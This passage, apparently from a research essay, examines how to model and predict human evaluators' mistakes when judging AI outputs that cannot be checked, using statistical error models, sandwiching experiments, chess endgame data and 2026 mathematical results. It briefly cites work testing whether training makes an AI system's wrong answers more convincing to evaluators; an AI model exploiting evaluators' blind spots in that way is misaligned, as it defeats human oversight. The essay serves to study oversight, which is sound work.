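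The full method estimates separate error rates for each true answer, because a reviewer may often approve faulty programs but rarely reject correct ones. These rates form a table called a confusion matrix. *BayesPath* (2026) used a variant to identify how an AI system misreads tissue images. The system looked at several views of each slide. Without any correct labels, the method recovered the system's main mistakes, such as reading heart tissue as muscle.

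The method depends on a strong assumption, which *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states explicitly. Given the true answer, evaluators' mistakes must be independent of one another, and each evaluator's chance of error must stay the same from item to item, so that someone is as likely to miss an obvious bug as a subtle one. In practice, everyone does worse on subtle bugs, which is enough to make their mistakes correlated.

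The method also can't determine from the votes alone whether people are usually right. If you reversed every inferred answer and assumed that every evaluator was usually wrong, the model would fit the votes equally well. Starting from the majority vote leads the method to the solution in which evaluators are usually right. That is reasonable on ordinary cases, but it is the wrong solution on cases that mislead most people.

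### When evaluators share an error

Suppose three evaluators, each 90% accurate, answer a yes-or-no question for which both answers are equally likely beforehand. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that all three are right is 0.9³ = 0.729, and the probability that all three are wrong is 0.1³ = 0.001. When all three agree, they are right 0.729/0.730 ≈ 99.9% of the time.

Now suppose all three make the same error on 5% of cases and behave as before on the other 95%. They agree on the right answer in 0.95 × 0.729 = 69.3% of cases and on the wrong one in 5% + 0.95 × 0.1% = 5.1% of cases. A unanimous verdict is now right only 69.3/(69.3 + 5.1) = 93% of the time, and the chance that it is wrong has risen from about 1 in 730 to about 1 in 15.

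Each evaluator's accuracy has also dropped, from 90% to 85.5%, but that explains little of the change. Three independent evaluators with 85.5% accuracy would still be right 99.5% of the time when they agreed. Adding evaluators doesn't help. With ten of them, unanimous verdicts would be right only 87% of the time, because ten people seldom all get an ordinary case right but always agree on a shared error.

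The Dawid-Skene method would not detect these shared errors. If wrong approvals and wrong rejections are equally common among them, these three evaluators produce exactly the same pattern of votes as three independent evaluators who are each 90.6% accurate. The method would fit the votes perfectly and still put the reliability of unanimous verdicts at 99.9%. Checking 200 cases would reveal the mistake, because the three would agree on about 149 and be wrong on about 10 of those, while the fitted model predicts none. But the checks would reveal it only if deliberation corrects the shared error.

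Using an AI system as one of the evaluators doesn't guarantee that the evaluators' errors will be independent. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) assumes that people and language models tend to make the same mistakes on ambiguous tasks, and uses the human mistakes to estimate the models'. If that assumption is right, agreement between a person and a model is weakest as evidence on ambiguous tasks, where a second opinion would be most useful.

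### Modelling what the evaluator believed

Lang and Forré try to represent why a verdict is wrong. They describe each output by its features, and give each feature a strength that measures how far it is present. The evaluator attaches a value to every feature, which may be negative. Her score for an output depends on the strengths she believes it has, while the score it deserves depends on the true ones:

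evaluator's score = sum over features of (believed strength × value)

deserved score = sum over features of (true strength × value)

Subtracting the second from the first gives the evaluation error:

error = sum over features of ((believed strength − true strength) × value)

In the experiment with the simulated robot hand, the important feature is whether the hand grasps the ball. Suppose a grasp is worth 10 points. When the hand is only in front of the ball, the true strength is 0, but on video it looks like 1, so the error is (1 − 0) × 10 = 10 points. Researchers who knew the believed strength would credit those points to grasping.

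This approach can also correct a score when the evaluator missed something. In an example from Lang and Forré, to which I have added only round numbers, an evaluator gives 5 points to a working program without noticing its security flaw.

Suppose an evaluator gives a working program 5 points without noticing its security flaw. Researchers can't tell from this score how she regards security flaws, and a reward fitted to such scores could even favour them. She then spots the same kind of flaw in another working program and gives it −3. Researchers can infer that she gives 5 points for a working program and subtracts 8 for the flaw. They can lower the first score to −3 as well, although she never saw the flaw there.

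Evaluators need to notice a given kind of flaw only some of the time. If none of them ever notices it, researchers can't infer from the scores how much it matters to the evaluators, unless they already know something about the evaluators' values.

To use the method, researchers must already know every feature that matters to the evaluator, the true strength of each feature in every output, and the strength she would believe it to have. They infer only her values. The true strengths are the hardest to obtain, because knowing them is close to knowing the true answer. For example, to correct the first program's score, researchers had to know that the program contained a flaw.

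Lang and Forré suggest that a very capable AI model could supply this knowledge. Its internal representations would stand for the true strengths. To represent the evaluator's beliefs, researchers could prompt the same model to think like a typical evaluator, or use a version from earlier in its training that might miss what people miss. They call this part of the proposal speculative and report no experiments. An earlier version would know less, but the gaps in its knowledge might differ from a person's.

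### What each model carries to a new case

Suppose researchers have fitted all three models to verdicts on summaries of medical trials, and the same evaluators must now judge summaries of economic research. The Rasch model carries over each evaluator's ability, but it also needs a difficulty score for the new summaries, and no one has checked the verdicts needed to estimate it. The Dawid-Skene method carries over each evaluator's error rate, so if Ana approved 20% of faulty medical summaries, it predicts that she will approve 20% of faulty economic ones. A belief model carries over the cause of an evaluator's errors, so if Ana tends to overlook missing comparison groups, it predicts that she will approve an economic summary with that flaw.

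Knowing what causes errors should still help predict them when the mix of cases changes. Suppose evaluators misjudge 35% of answers written in a confident tone and 5% of the rest. If half the answers are confident, the overall error rate is 20%. On harder questions, 90% of the answers might be confident. Carrying over the overall rate would still give a prediction of 20%, while using the separate rate for each tone would give 0.9 × 35% + 0.1 × 5% = 32%.

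That prediction is better only if the tone causes the errors. Perhaps the AI system sounds more confident on technical subjects, and the evaluators make mistakes because they don't know those subjects. If developers trained the system to sound modest, a model based on tone would predict an error rate of 5%, but the evaluators would make as many mistakes as before. To find out, researchers could rewrite the same answers in both tones and see whether the error rate changes.

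Even a genuine cause of error is useful only if researchers can detect it in a new case without knowing the true answer. They can easily detect an argument's tone, for example, but not a subtle mistake in a proof. They also have to assume that no important new causes appear, such as arguments too long for any evaluator to follow. And they can't separate people's biases from their values using a record of choices without further assumptions. A fitted error rate requires far fewer assumptions. It includes every error whatever the cause, and if the new cases closely resemble the old ones, it may well be more accurate than an incomplete list of causes. But uncheckable cases probably don't resemble the old ones closely enough, which is the main reason to model the causes despite the extra assumptions.

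### Language models as predictors of human mistakes

A language model can read a new case, so it might be able to supply the missing difficulty score. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 models by asking them to estimate how hard exam questions were for students and comparing the estimates with real results. The average rank correlation was 0.28, where 1 means the model put the questions in the right order and 0 means its order was unrelated to the right one. The best model, GPT-4.1, reached 0.44. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, the average was only 0.13.

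The models generally underestimated how much students would struggle, and their estimates matched one another more closely than they matched the students' results. Asking the models to imagine weak, average and strong students, then averaging the estimates, raised the correlation to 0.35. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better, but the more capable models in the group didn't reliably do better, and GPT-5 scored 0.34. The models also had the correct answers, which they wouldn't have in a case no one can check.

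Other researchers have tried to predict the mistakes themselves. *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (Ross and Andreas, 2025) used 1,857 school mathematics questions for which teachers had written wrong answers and labelled many of the misconceptions behind them. For example, a pupil who thinks that the range of a set of numbers is its largest member will say that the range of 2, 2, 4, 17 and −10 is 17, when it is 27. To create training examples, a language model guessed the misconception behind a wrong answer, then simulated a pupil who had it. If the simulated pupil gave the same wrong answer, the example counted for more in training.

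Training on these examples improved the model's accuracy at predicting a wrong answer from a misconception by up to 9%, and its score at inferring the misconception from the answer by 15%. The test questions were new, which is some evidence that a named cause can carry over from one question to another. But they came from the same collection as the other questions, and teachers had written the wrong answers to fit particular misconceptions, which real pupils' mistakes probably fit less neatly.

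A more ambitious approach is to train a language model on human behaviour in general. The best-known example is Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 trained on more than 10 million choices by some 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026) tested Centaur in a field it hadn't trained on, using nine earlier studies in which people read computer code and answered questions about it, such as what a program would output. Centaur predicted the answers better than the original Llama in seven of the nine studies. On average, it gave the answer a person chose a probability of about 20%, compared with 16% for Llama.

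Three of the nine studies were about short code patterns known to mislead readers, so they come closest to testing whether a model can predict systematic errors. Compared with Llama, Centaur had a very small advantage in one, no clear advantage in another, and did slightly worse in the third. Lehmen and colleagues suggest that such patterns may involve mental processes that the psychology experiments seldom covered. Centaur did predict better overall, but that result includes correct answers and ratings of how readable the code was, so it doesn't show that Centaur predicts mistakes better.

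In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained 14 smaller models on the same psychology data. All 14 predicted the choices of new participants in familiar experiments better than the best model without this training, but only three of them did so on 18 unfamiliar experiments. Model size made little difference on the familiar experiments, but larger models did clearly better on the unfamiliar ones. All 14 were small by current standards, so a still larger model might do better on these. More participants in the same experiments would probably add little, and Oh and Gobet conclude that the range of experiments in the training data limits these models.

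A language model can also reproduce a human error rate for the wrong reason. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) examined tasks in which people learn from the results of their earlier choices. The models' overall choices resembled people's, but they came from a strong tendency, absent in people, to follow the most recent results. *CogBattery* (2026), which compared 54 models with published human data on 13 kinds of task, also warns that a model can show a bias in the same direction as people without making the same errors. Researchers who use a model to predict evaluators' mistakes should therefore compare its errors with people's case by case, because a model that matches people's average on one set of cases may not match it on another.

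## Testing the model on harder cases whose answers are known

An error model can match people's mistakes on the cases used to build it and still fail on harder ones. Researchers can test for this by treating some cases with known answers as if they were uncheckable. They sort the cases into difficulty tiers, fit the model on the easier tiers, and record its prediction for a harder tier before looking at that tier's answers.

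### Holding back a whole tier

Researchers usually test a model by setting aside a random part of the data, say 200 cases out of 1,000, fitting the model to the rest, and checking its predictions on the 200. This is a good test if they plan to use the model on more cases of the same kind. But if all 1,000 cases come from tiers 1 to 3, a good score on the 200 is no evidence of how well the model predicts errors in tier 4.

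A random split can also make a model look better than it is. If ten people judged each case, some of their verdicts on a case will end up in the fitting data and others in the test data. The model can then do well by memorizing which cases people get wrong, which won't help with a new case.

Researchers need to sort the cases into tiers without looking at the errors, for example by the level of an exam, the number of steps in a proof or the time an expert needs. If they sort by error rate instead, the rates will rise from tier to tier whatever the cases are like, and no one will know which tier a new case belongs in.

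The written prediction should include a range, because a loose prediction is easy to fulfil. The computer scientist Bill Gasarch gives an example in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, a 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity. In January 2026, he predicted that the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems, would be proved by 2046. An AI system proved it that same year. His prediction was literally right, but he counts it as wrong because he had been thinking of 10 to 20 years.

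Each tier can serve as a test only once. If the model fails on tier 4 and researchers adjust it until it fits, tier 4 has become fitting data, and they need tier 5 to test the new version.

### Rules that fit the same data

Suppose evaluators make errors on 4% of cases in tier 1, 8% in tier 2 and 16% in tier 3. The error rate doubles with each tier, so the obvious prediction is 32% in tier 4 and 64% in tier 5.

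Another rule extends a straight line through the log-odds of an error. The odds are the share of wrong verdicts divided by the share of right ones, so in tier 1 they are 4/96. The natural logarithms of the odds in the first three tiers are −3.18, −2.44 and −1.66, a rise of about 0.76 per tier. Extending the line gives −0.91 for tier 4 and −0.15 for tier 5, or error rates of 29% and 46%.

On tiers 1 to 3, the two rules never differ by much more than a tenth of a percentage point. A random test set from those tiers would need hundreds of thousands of cases to tell them apart.

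Researchers now reveal the answers for 200 cases in tier 4 and find 60 errors, or 30%. The standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 200) = 3.2 percentage points, so chance could easily explain how far each prediction is from 30%. Even with 800 cases, the gap between the predictions would be only about two standard errors.

A third rule also passes. It assumes that evaluators who are lost on a yes-or-no question guess, and so are wrong half the time. The share who are lost is then twice the error rate, or 8%, 16% and 32% in the first three tiers. A straight line through the log-odds of those shares predicts that 52% will be lost in tier 4 and 71% in tier 5, which means error rates of 26% and 36%. The observed error rate in tier 4 was 30%, only a little more than one standard error from the predicted 26%.

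| Rule | Tier 4 | Tier 5 | What to do with yes-or-no verdicts in tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 32% | 64% | Reverse them |
| Straight line in log-odds | 29% | 46% | Give them almost no weight |
| Log-odds with guessing | 26% | 36% | Give them some weight |

In tier 5, the choice of rule determines whether reversing the verdicts makes them more or less accurate. If the doubling rule is correct, 360 of every 1,000 verdicts are right, and reversing them all raises that to 640. If the guessing rule is correct, 640 are right, and reversing them all lowers that to 360.

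The doubling rule must break down by tier 6, where it predicts an error rate of 128%, but it could still hold in tier 5. Checking 200 cases in tier 5 would easily distinguish the rules, since their predictions are at least 10 points apart. If no one can check tier 5, the choice between the rules has to rest on other evidence, such as whether evaluators who are lost really do guess.

Mistakes in the answers also make it harder to choose between the rules. In tier 4, the "known" answers may be deliberated verdicts. If 10% of them are wrong, and those mistakes are unrelated to the evaluators' mistakes, an observed error rate of 30% implies a true rate of 25%, because 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30. That is closest to the guessing rule's prediction, but not far enough from the other rules' predictions to exclude them. Harder tiers usually have less reliable answers, so this problem tends to be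 worse where the test matters most.

### Giving researchers answers that evaluators lack

One way to get reliable answers to hard questions is to choose evaluators who struggle with questions that researchers or experts can answer. The AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed this approach, called sandwiching, in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues first tried it in 2022. The name refers to the AI system's ability, which lies between that of the non-experts and the experts.

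The full design has two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts try without expert help to get reliable work out of the system, until they are convinced they have succeeded. For example, people with no medical training might try to make a language model give only sound medical advice. In the outer loop, experts examine the result, and the researchers change the method and start again. The aim is a method that works on the first attempt, because on an uncheckable task there would be no experts to report a failure.

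Bowman and colleagues simplified this by letting participants only chat with the assistant, not retrain it, and by using an existing answer key in place of the experts. They used the reading questions with a five-minute limit and MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many academic and professional subjects. On both tasks, people working with the assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

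Each task had five participants, and the researchers left one out of each analysis. On MMLU, the excluded participant scored 84% without help, while the others averaged 57%. The exclusions make sense because someone who already knows more than the system isn't in the position of a non-expert. For the same reason, researchers may have to sort cases into tiers separately for each evaluator.

The experiment tested a method of supervision, but its materials could also be used to test an error model. MMLU includes questions from high-school, undergraduate and professional exams. Researchers could fit a model to non-experts' mistakes on the first two levels and use it to predict their mistakes on the third.

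Later studies have used the same kind of gap in knowledge. Wen and colleagues withheld the correct answers from evaluators to see whether training had made wrong answers more convincing. *FindTheFlaws* provides experts' notes that researchers can use to check a non-expert's reasons.

When researchers make a task hard by limiting time, as with the reading questions, most of the errors they collect come from haste. Those errors may be a poor guide to the ones people make because they lack knowledge.

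Completed research that the participants haven't seen comes closer to real uncertainty. Suppose a laboratory has finished 200 experiments, each comparing two ways of training a model, but hasn't published the results. An AI system reads the plan for each experiment and argues that one method will win. Evaluators accept or reject the argument, and the researchers then compare the evaluators' verdicts with the experimental results. No one knew the answers when the laboratory planned the experiments, so the evaluators face the same difficulty as the original scientists did.

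In this design, the evaluators and the AI system must not have seen the results, which rules out most published work. The laboratory should include experiments that gave dull or confusing results, because a collection of clear successes would be easier to judge. It should also repeat some of the experiments, since a single result can be a fluke. Even then, the test covers only questions that an experiment could answer.

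### Chess endgames

The chess endgames described earlier avoid the problem of unreliable answers. An ordinary chess program plays very well but can't guarantee that the move it picks is best. In positions with up to six pieces, though, the best move is known for certain, because computers have worked backwards from finished positions, such as checkmates, and recorded the results in a table.

Anderson and colleagues took about 200 million games amateurs had played online and about 1 million tournament games by the world's strongest players. They kept every position in the table except those where the player to move was already losing, because no move could make the result worse. That left 24.6 million moves by amateurs and 880,000 by the strongest players.

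Someone who moved at random would blunder at a rate equal to the position's danger, the share of legal moves that are blunders. Real players do much better, and a simple formula roughly matches their blunder rates:

blunder rate = danger / (c − (c − 1) × danger)

Here c is how many times more likely a player is to choose a given safe move than a given blunder. The best-fitting value of c is about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the elite. At a danger of 0.6, the formula gives blunder rates of about 9% and 1.5%.

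The formula shows how a held-out tier can expose a bad extrapolation. For amateurs, it gives blunder rates of 2.8%, 6.3% and 13.5% at dangers of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The rate slightly more than doubles at each step, and extending that pattern to a danger of 0.9 predicts 30%. Extending a straight line in log-odds predicts 27%. The formula gives 37.5%, so both predictions are too low.

The predictions fail because the tiers are less evenly spaced than they look. With 20 legal moves, raising the danger from 0.5 to 0.7 reduces the safe moves from 10 to 6, a 40% loss, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 reduces them from 6 to 2, a 67% loss. A rule can have the right mathematical form and still fail if the scale of difficulty is wrong. Researchers who sort AI outputs by length or exam level have no guarantee that their tiers are evenly spaced either.

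Blunder rates fell steadily as ratings rose, then levelled off among the best players. Even so, elite players rated 2700 blundered more often at a danger of 0.9 than amateurs rated 1200 did at a danger of 0.3.

The blunder rate was nearly flat until players had about ten seconds remaining, then rose sharply. Extra time helped stronger players more, which fits the finding by Lawson and colleagues that slowing down helps people who already know what to do. In the most dangerous positions, extra time helped everyone proportionally less.

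In some positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones, which is the most awkward result for an error model. Anderson and colleagues could identify these positions because certain positions occur thousands of times in the data. In some other positions, skill made no difference. In the examples, the player to move had a forced win and could at worst draw, so the stronger players had nothing to gain from giving up the win to set a trap.

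A model that included only the average effect of skill would predict a change in the wrong direction there. Developers could make a similar mistake if they replaced ordinary evaluators with experts on the hardest cases and assumed that the error rate must fall. It is safer to compare experts with non-experts on each kind of case in the held-out tier, not just on the tier as a whole.

In an online quiz, 720 chess enthusiasts saw pairs of positions and guessed in which one the player had blundered. They were right 69% of the time and the model 79%, but the model had an unfair advantage because its input identified which moves were blunders. The main prediction task mixed positions of every level of danger, so the model's accuracy on it is not evidence that it would extrapolate.

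### Confidence on hard and easy questions

Evaluators can predict their own errors by stating how confident they are. If they are wrong on 20% of the easy cases where they say they are 80% sure, developers might hope the same holds for hard cases.

In 1977, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported that people tended to be overconfident on hard sets of questions and less overconfident, or even underconfident, on easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect. Confidence drops as questions get harder, but accuracy drops faster. For example, people might be 85% sure and 90% right on an easy set, then 70% sure and 55% right on a hard one. Researchers who had only the easy set would conclude that people are underconfident, and would trust people's answers to hard questions more when they should trust them less.

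Part of the effect may come from how researchers sort the questions. Suppose 20 people answer a large set of yes-or-no questions. Each person has a 75% chance of getting any question right and always reports 75% confidence, so everyone is perfectly calibrated and all the questions are equally hard. By luck, some questions will get 18 correct answers and others only 12. If researchers label the half with the most correct answers "easy" and the rest "hard", people will look underconfident on the easy half, where accuracy will be about 83%, and overconfident on the hard half, where it will be about 67%.

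The ends of the confidence scale have a similar effect. On a yes-or-no question, confidence normally runs from 50% to 100%. Random variation in stated confidence can therefore only make someone who is always right look underconfident and someone who is right half the time look overconfident, which pushes the averages towards the hard-easy pattern. Peter Juslin and two co-authors made both arguments in 2000 and concluded that little of the hard-easy effect was left once researchers allowed for such problems.

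Researchers can remove the sorting problem by using one group of people to decide which questions are hard and another to measure confidence. In the example, both halves would then return to about 75%. Any overconfidence that remains in the hard tier needs another explanation, which could be a real bias or a set of trick questions. Only a bias that people carry from question to question would help predict errors on new cases.

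### Questions that became checkable in 2026

In 2026, AI systems settled many mathematical questions whose answers experts could only guess. Computers checked many of the proofs with Lean, a language in which a program verifies every step. People still have to check that the Lean statement is the one they meant, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains. But reading a short statement is much easier than judging a hundred-page proof, so these cases can serve as an unplanned test of expert judgement.

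The largest check covered the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians had written the proof in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company used dozens of AI agents to translate the proof into Lean in 24 days. Most of the problems they found were minor, such as misprints, errors in tables and missing conditions, but 34 departures from the published record were more noteworthy, or about one for every 440 pages.

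The most serious error was in the published proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) reports that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true. The faulty argument dates from 1986, according to the Chinese news report *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (Huxiu, 2026), and the team repaired the gap with the help of two specialists in the field. Experts had therefore been right about the theorem for forty years, even though its published proof contained a mistake.

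An error model has to separate those two verdicts. Mathematicians often believe a result for several reasons at once, and a broken step can usually be replaced. The classification turned out to be correct, although a naive model in which any serious problem ruins a proof would have given it less than one chance in a trillion, at one such problem every 440 pages over 15,000 pages. The case is also favourable, because a project like Axiom's can end in a complete formal proof only if the theorem is true.

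Expert expectations were less accurate for the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of whether a list of simple conditions on true-or-false variables can all hold at once. Trying every combination of values for n variables takes up to 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis was that the number of steps grows exponentially with n for every method, though possibly more slowly than 2ⁿ. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October, and Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out that many other results had assumed it. Those results are now unsupported, though some may still be true.

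No experiment on real inputs could have revealed the mistake. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm tries every combination unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. Timing it on inputs that fit in a computer's memory would therefore show no improvement over exhaustive search. A rule fitted to those timings would pass every held-out test anyone could run and still be wrong about larger inputs.

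Expectations were also wrong about matrix multiplication, a basic operation in computing. The exponent of matrix multiplication measures how fast the work grows as the matrices get larger. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes how the best known upper limit fell from 3 to 2.81 in 1969 and to about 2.371 by 2024. The exponent can't be below 2, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. OpenAI's AI proved in the autumn that it is 9/4, or 2.25. The falling limits were consistent with both values, much as 60 errors in 200 cases were consistent with several rules in the earlier example.

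For the Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, the cases that could be checked did point to the right answer about the rest. The hypothesis makes a claim about infinitely many numbers, the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers. Computers had checked trillions of these zeros without finding an exception, and most mathematicians expected the hypothesis to be true. The proof came in November, and Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) now ranks P versus NP as the biggest open problem in mathematics.

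Experts were wrong in two of these three cases, but three cases are too few to show that experts are usually wrong about hard questions. Even if the three were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 9% to 99%. They are far from random, because they are famous partly for resisting proof for so long, and surprising answers get more attention than expected ones. The experts were also predicting whether a statement was true, which is a different task from judging a piece of AI-written work.

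The three cases do show that an expectation can be wrong even when many experts share it after decades of thought. That is enough to reject any error model that treats long deliberation and wide agreement as proof, but not enough to estimate how often such agreement is wrong.

Probabilities that experts wrote down in advance are more useful than a general impression of what the field believed. In 2018, the complexity theorist Ryan Williams published estimates for a list of open questions, which Seto's *Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* reproduces. He gave the Exponential Time Hypothesis a 70% chance of being true and its stronger version, SETH, 25%. He gave 5% to the claim that random coin flips let programs with very little memory solve more problems. All three turned out to be false. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) lists the proof that settled the last one.

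His squared errors are 0.49, 0.06 and 0.003, an average of about 0.185. Despite the large miss on the first question, that is better than the 0.25 he would have scored by answering 50% every time. The three questions aren't separate tests, however, because SETH implies the ordinary hypothesis, so refuting the ordinary hypothesis refuted both.

A larger sample exists, but it has a selection problem. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October release covered 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given its model. The answer was a counterexample in 78 of the 372 (21%). That isn't the rate at which experts were wrong, because a general argument can also disprove a conjecture, and for many of the problems no one had recorded which answer experts expected.

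Even with a record of every expectation, the solved problems could give a wrong estimate of how often experts err. Suppose experts were right about 3,600 of the 4,000 problems and wrong about 400, and that the problems they were wrong about are easier to solve because a single counterexample is enough. If the AI system solved 7% of the first group and 30% of the second, it would solve 252 + 120 = 372 problems. Experts would have been wrong about 32% of the solved problems but only 10% of all 4,000. If the problems they were wrong about were harder to solve, the solved problems would instead understate the experts' error rate.

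A better test would start with problems that are still open. Experts could write down a probability for each one now, and researchers could fit an error model to the first answers that arrive and test it on later ones. The problems that take longest to solve are probably harder on average, so the later answers would form a rough difficulty tier. The test would still leave out problems that no one ever solves.

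## What checkable cases cannot show about uncheckable ones

Such a test would leave out problems that no one ever solves, however many experts took part. Statisticians distinguish this kind of gap from an ordinary shortage of data. They call a quantity identifiable if enough data of the available kind would determine it. If two values would produce exactly the same data, the quantity isn't identifiable, and more such data won't help.

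In the earlier example, the deliberating panel disagreed with 22% of the evaluators' quick verdicts, although 30% of those verdicts were wrong. The disagreement rate would also be 22% if the evaluators were wrong on 21% of cases, the panel was wrong on 1%, and they were never wrong on the same case. A million more cases would give a more precise estimate of the disagreement rate, but would not show whether the evaluators' error rate is 30% or 21%.

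If researchers assume that the panel is always right, the evaluators' error rate must be 22%. An assumption like this, which determines a quantity that the data alone cannot, is called an identifying assumption. The economist Charles Manski points out in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003) that every inference from data also rests on assumptions about the population and how the sample came from it. Extrapolating from checkable cases to uncheckable ones requires several such assumptions.

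### Errors that no reviewer found

Suppose two reviewers separately search a long AI-written document for errors. The first finds 40 and the second finds 30, with 20 on both lists. The second finds 20 of the first's 40, so she seems to catch about half of all errors. If her 30 are half of the total, the document contains 60. Together they find 40 + 30 − 20 = 50, which leaves about 10 unfound.

This method is called capture-recapture, because ecologists use it to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. The mathematician George Pólya suggested using it for proofreading in 1975, as Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, recounts. If a text has e errors and the reviewers notice each one with probabilities p and q, they will find about a = pe and b = qe errors. If they work independently, about c = pqe errors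 will be on both lists. The total is then

ab/c = (pe × qe) / (pqe) = e.

Klazar proved that, under these assumptions, the estimate almost always comes within any chosen percentage of the truth once the text has enough errors. With only about 60 errors, as in the example, the standard error is about 5.5, so the true total could easily be 55 or 65.

The estimate can be much further off if the assumptions fail. Suppose the document also contains 100 errors that only a tax lawyer would notice, and neither reviewer is a tax lawyer. They still find 40 and 30 errors, with 20 in common, and still estimate that 10 remain, when 110 actually do. The estimate would be the same with 1,000 such errors, because errors that neither reviewer can find don't affect any of the three counts.

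Assuming that the reviewers could in principle find every error doesn't solve the problem, because some errors may be much harder to find than others. Here is a document with 100 errors that would produce the same counts:

| | Number of errors | First reviewer finds | Second reviewer finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy errors | 28 | 24 | 21 | 18 |
| Hard errors | 72 | 16 | 9 | 2 |
| All errors | 100 | 40 | 30 | 20 |

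The reviewers work independently within each group of errors, but the easy errors make their lists overlap more than independence would predict across the whole document. The estimate is still 60 errors, which implies that 10 remain when 50 actually do. Ecologists know this problem well, and *Probit models for capture-recapture data subject to imperfect detection* (2014) names unequal chances of detection as a common cause of underestimates. The estimate may instead be too high if one reviewer is good at arithmetic and the other at checking citations, because their lists will overlap very little.

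A third reviewer lets researchers replace the independence assumption with a weaker one. Suppose she finds 35 errors, including 8 new ones:

| | Both of the others found it | Only the first did | Only the second did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third reviewer found it | 12 | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| Third reviewer missed it | 8 | 10 | 5 | ? |

In the top row, (12 × 8) / (10 × 5) = 1.92. This ratio would be about 1 if the first two reviewers worked independently, so their lists overlap more than chance would explain. If researchers assume the ratio is the same in the bottom row, the missing number must be 12, because (8 × 12) / (10 × 5) = 1.92, and the estimated total is 70.

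No one can test that assumption without knowing the missing number. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, warn that models can fit the observed counts equally well and still give totals that differ by any amount. They worked with lists of civilians killed in the Kosovo war, where the number missing from every list matters a great deal. They advise stating the identifying assumption, justifying it from what is known about the case, and publishing no estimate if no assumption can be justified.

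Adding even more reviewers would not remove the difficulty. *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Link, 2003) showed that reasonable models can predict almost the same observations from populations of very different sizes. *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* (Link, 2004) gives worked examples with animals, one of which applies equally to six reviewers looking for errors.

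In one version of the example, the chance that a reviewer notices an error varies evenly from 0.9% to 76%. In the other, there are three kinds of error, which a reviewer notices 16%, 45% or 69% of the time. Both versions predict the same percentage of found errors on each number of lists from one to six (23.1% on one list, 22.9% on two, and so on). But for every 100 errors found, the first version implies that 22 remain and the second implies that 15 remain. Every error has at least a 5% chance of being found by someone, so the disagreement doesn't depend on undetectable errors. In another of Link's examples, two models that no one could tell apart without an extremely large sample predict 83 and 156 unseen animals for every 100 seen.

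Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini, in *On identifiability in capture-recapture models*, replied that the total is identifiable within several commonly used families of models. That helps only researchers who have a reason to choose one family over another, since Link's 83 and 156 come from two different families. Mao (2008), in *On the Nonidentifiability of Population Sizes*, showed that the data can still give a lower limit on the total. Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier (2016), in *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples*, propose counting only the individuals whose chance of capture exceeds some threshold, which gives much more reliable estimates. Researchers could likewise estimate the number of remaining errors that a reviewer would have at least a 10% chance of noticing. That estimate would help in deciding whether to hire another reviewer, but it leaves out the errors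 that make a case uncheckable.

### Kinds of error that haven't appeared yet

Developers may care less about the number of errors than about whether new kinds will appear. Ecologists have a similar problem with species. In the early 1940s, the naturalist Alexander Corbet returned from two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya and asked the statistician Ronald Fisher how many new species he would find in another two years. Corbet had caught 118 species exactly once, 74 twice, 44 three times and 24 four times. He also had counts for more common species.

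Fisher found an answer, and I. J. Good and George Toulmin later improved it. Their formula alternately adds and subtracts the counts: 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … = 75 new species. If Corbet would catch a species λ times on average in two years, the probability that he misses it on the first trip and catches it on the second is e^(−λ) × (1 − e^(−λ)). As a series, this is the probability of catching it exactly once in two years, minus the probability of catching it exactly twice, plus the probability of catching it exactly three times, and so on. Adding these up over all species gives the formula. According to *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (2026), when the second trip is no longer than the first, the formula's worst-case error is at most about twice that of the best possible method.

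The formula breaks down for longer trips. If the second trip is t times as long as the first, the formula has to multiply the number of species caught i times by tⁱ. Corbet caught six species exactly 15 times. For a four-year trip, t = 2, and those six species alone would add 6 × 2¹⁵ = 196,608 to the forecast.

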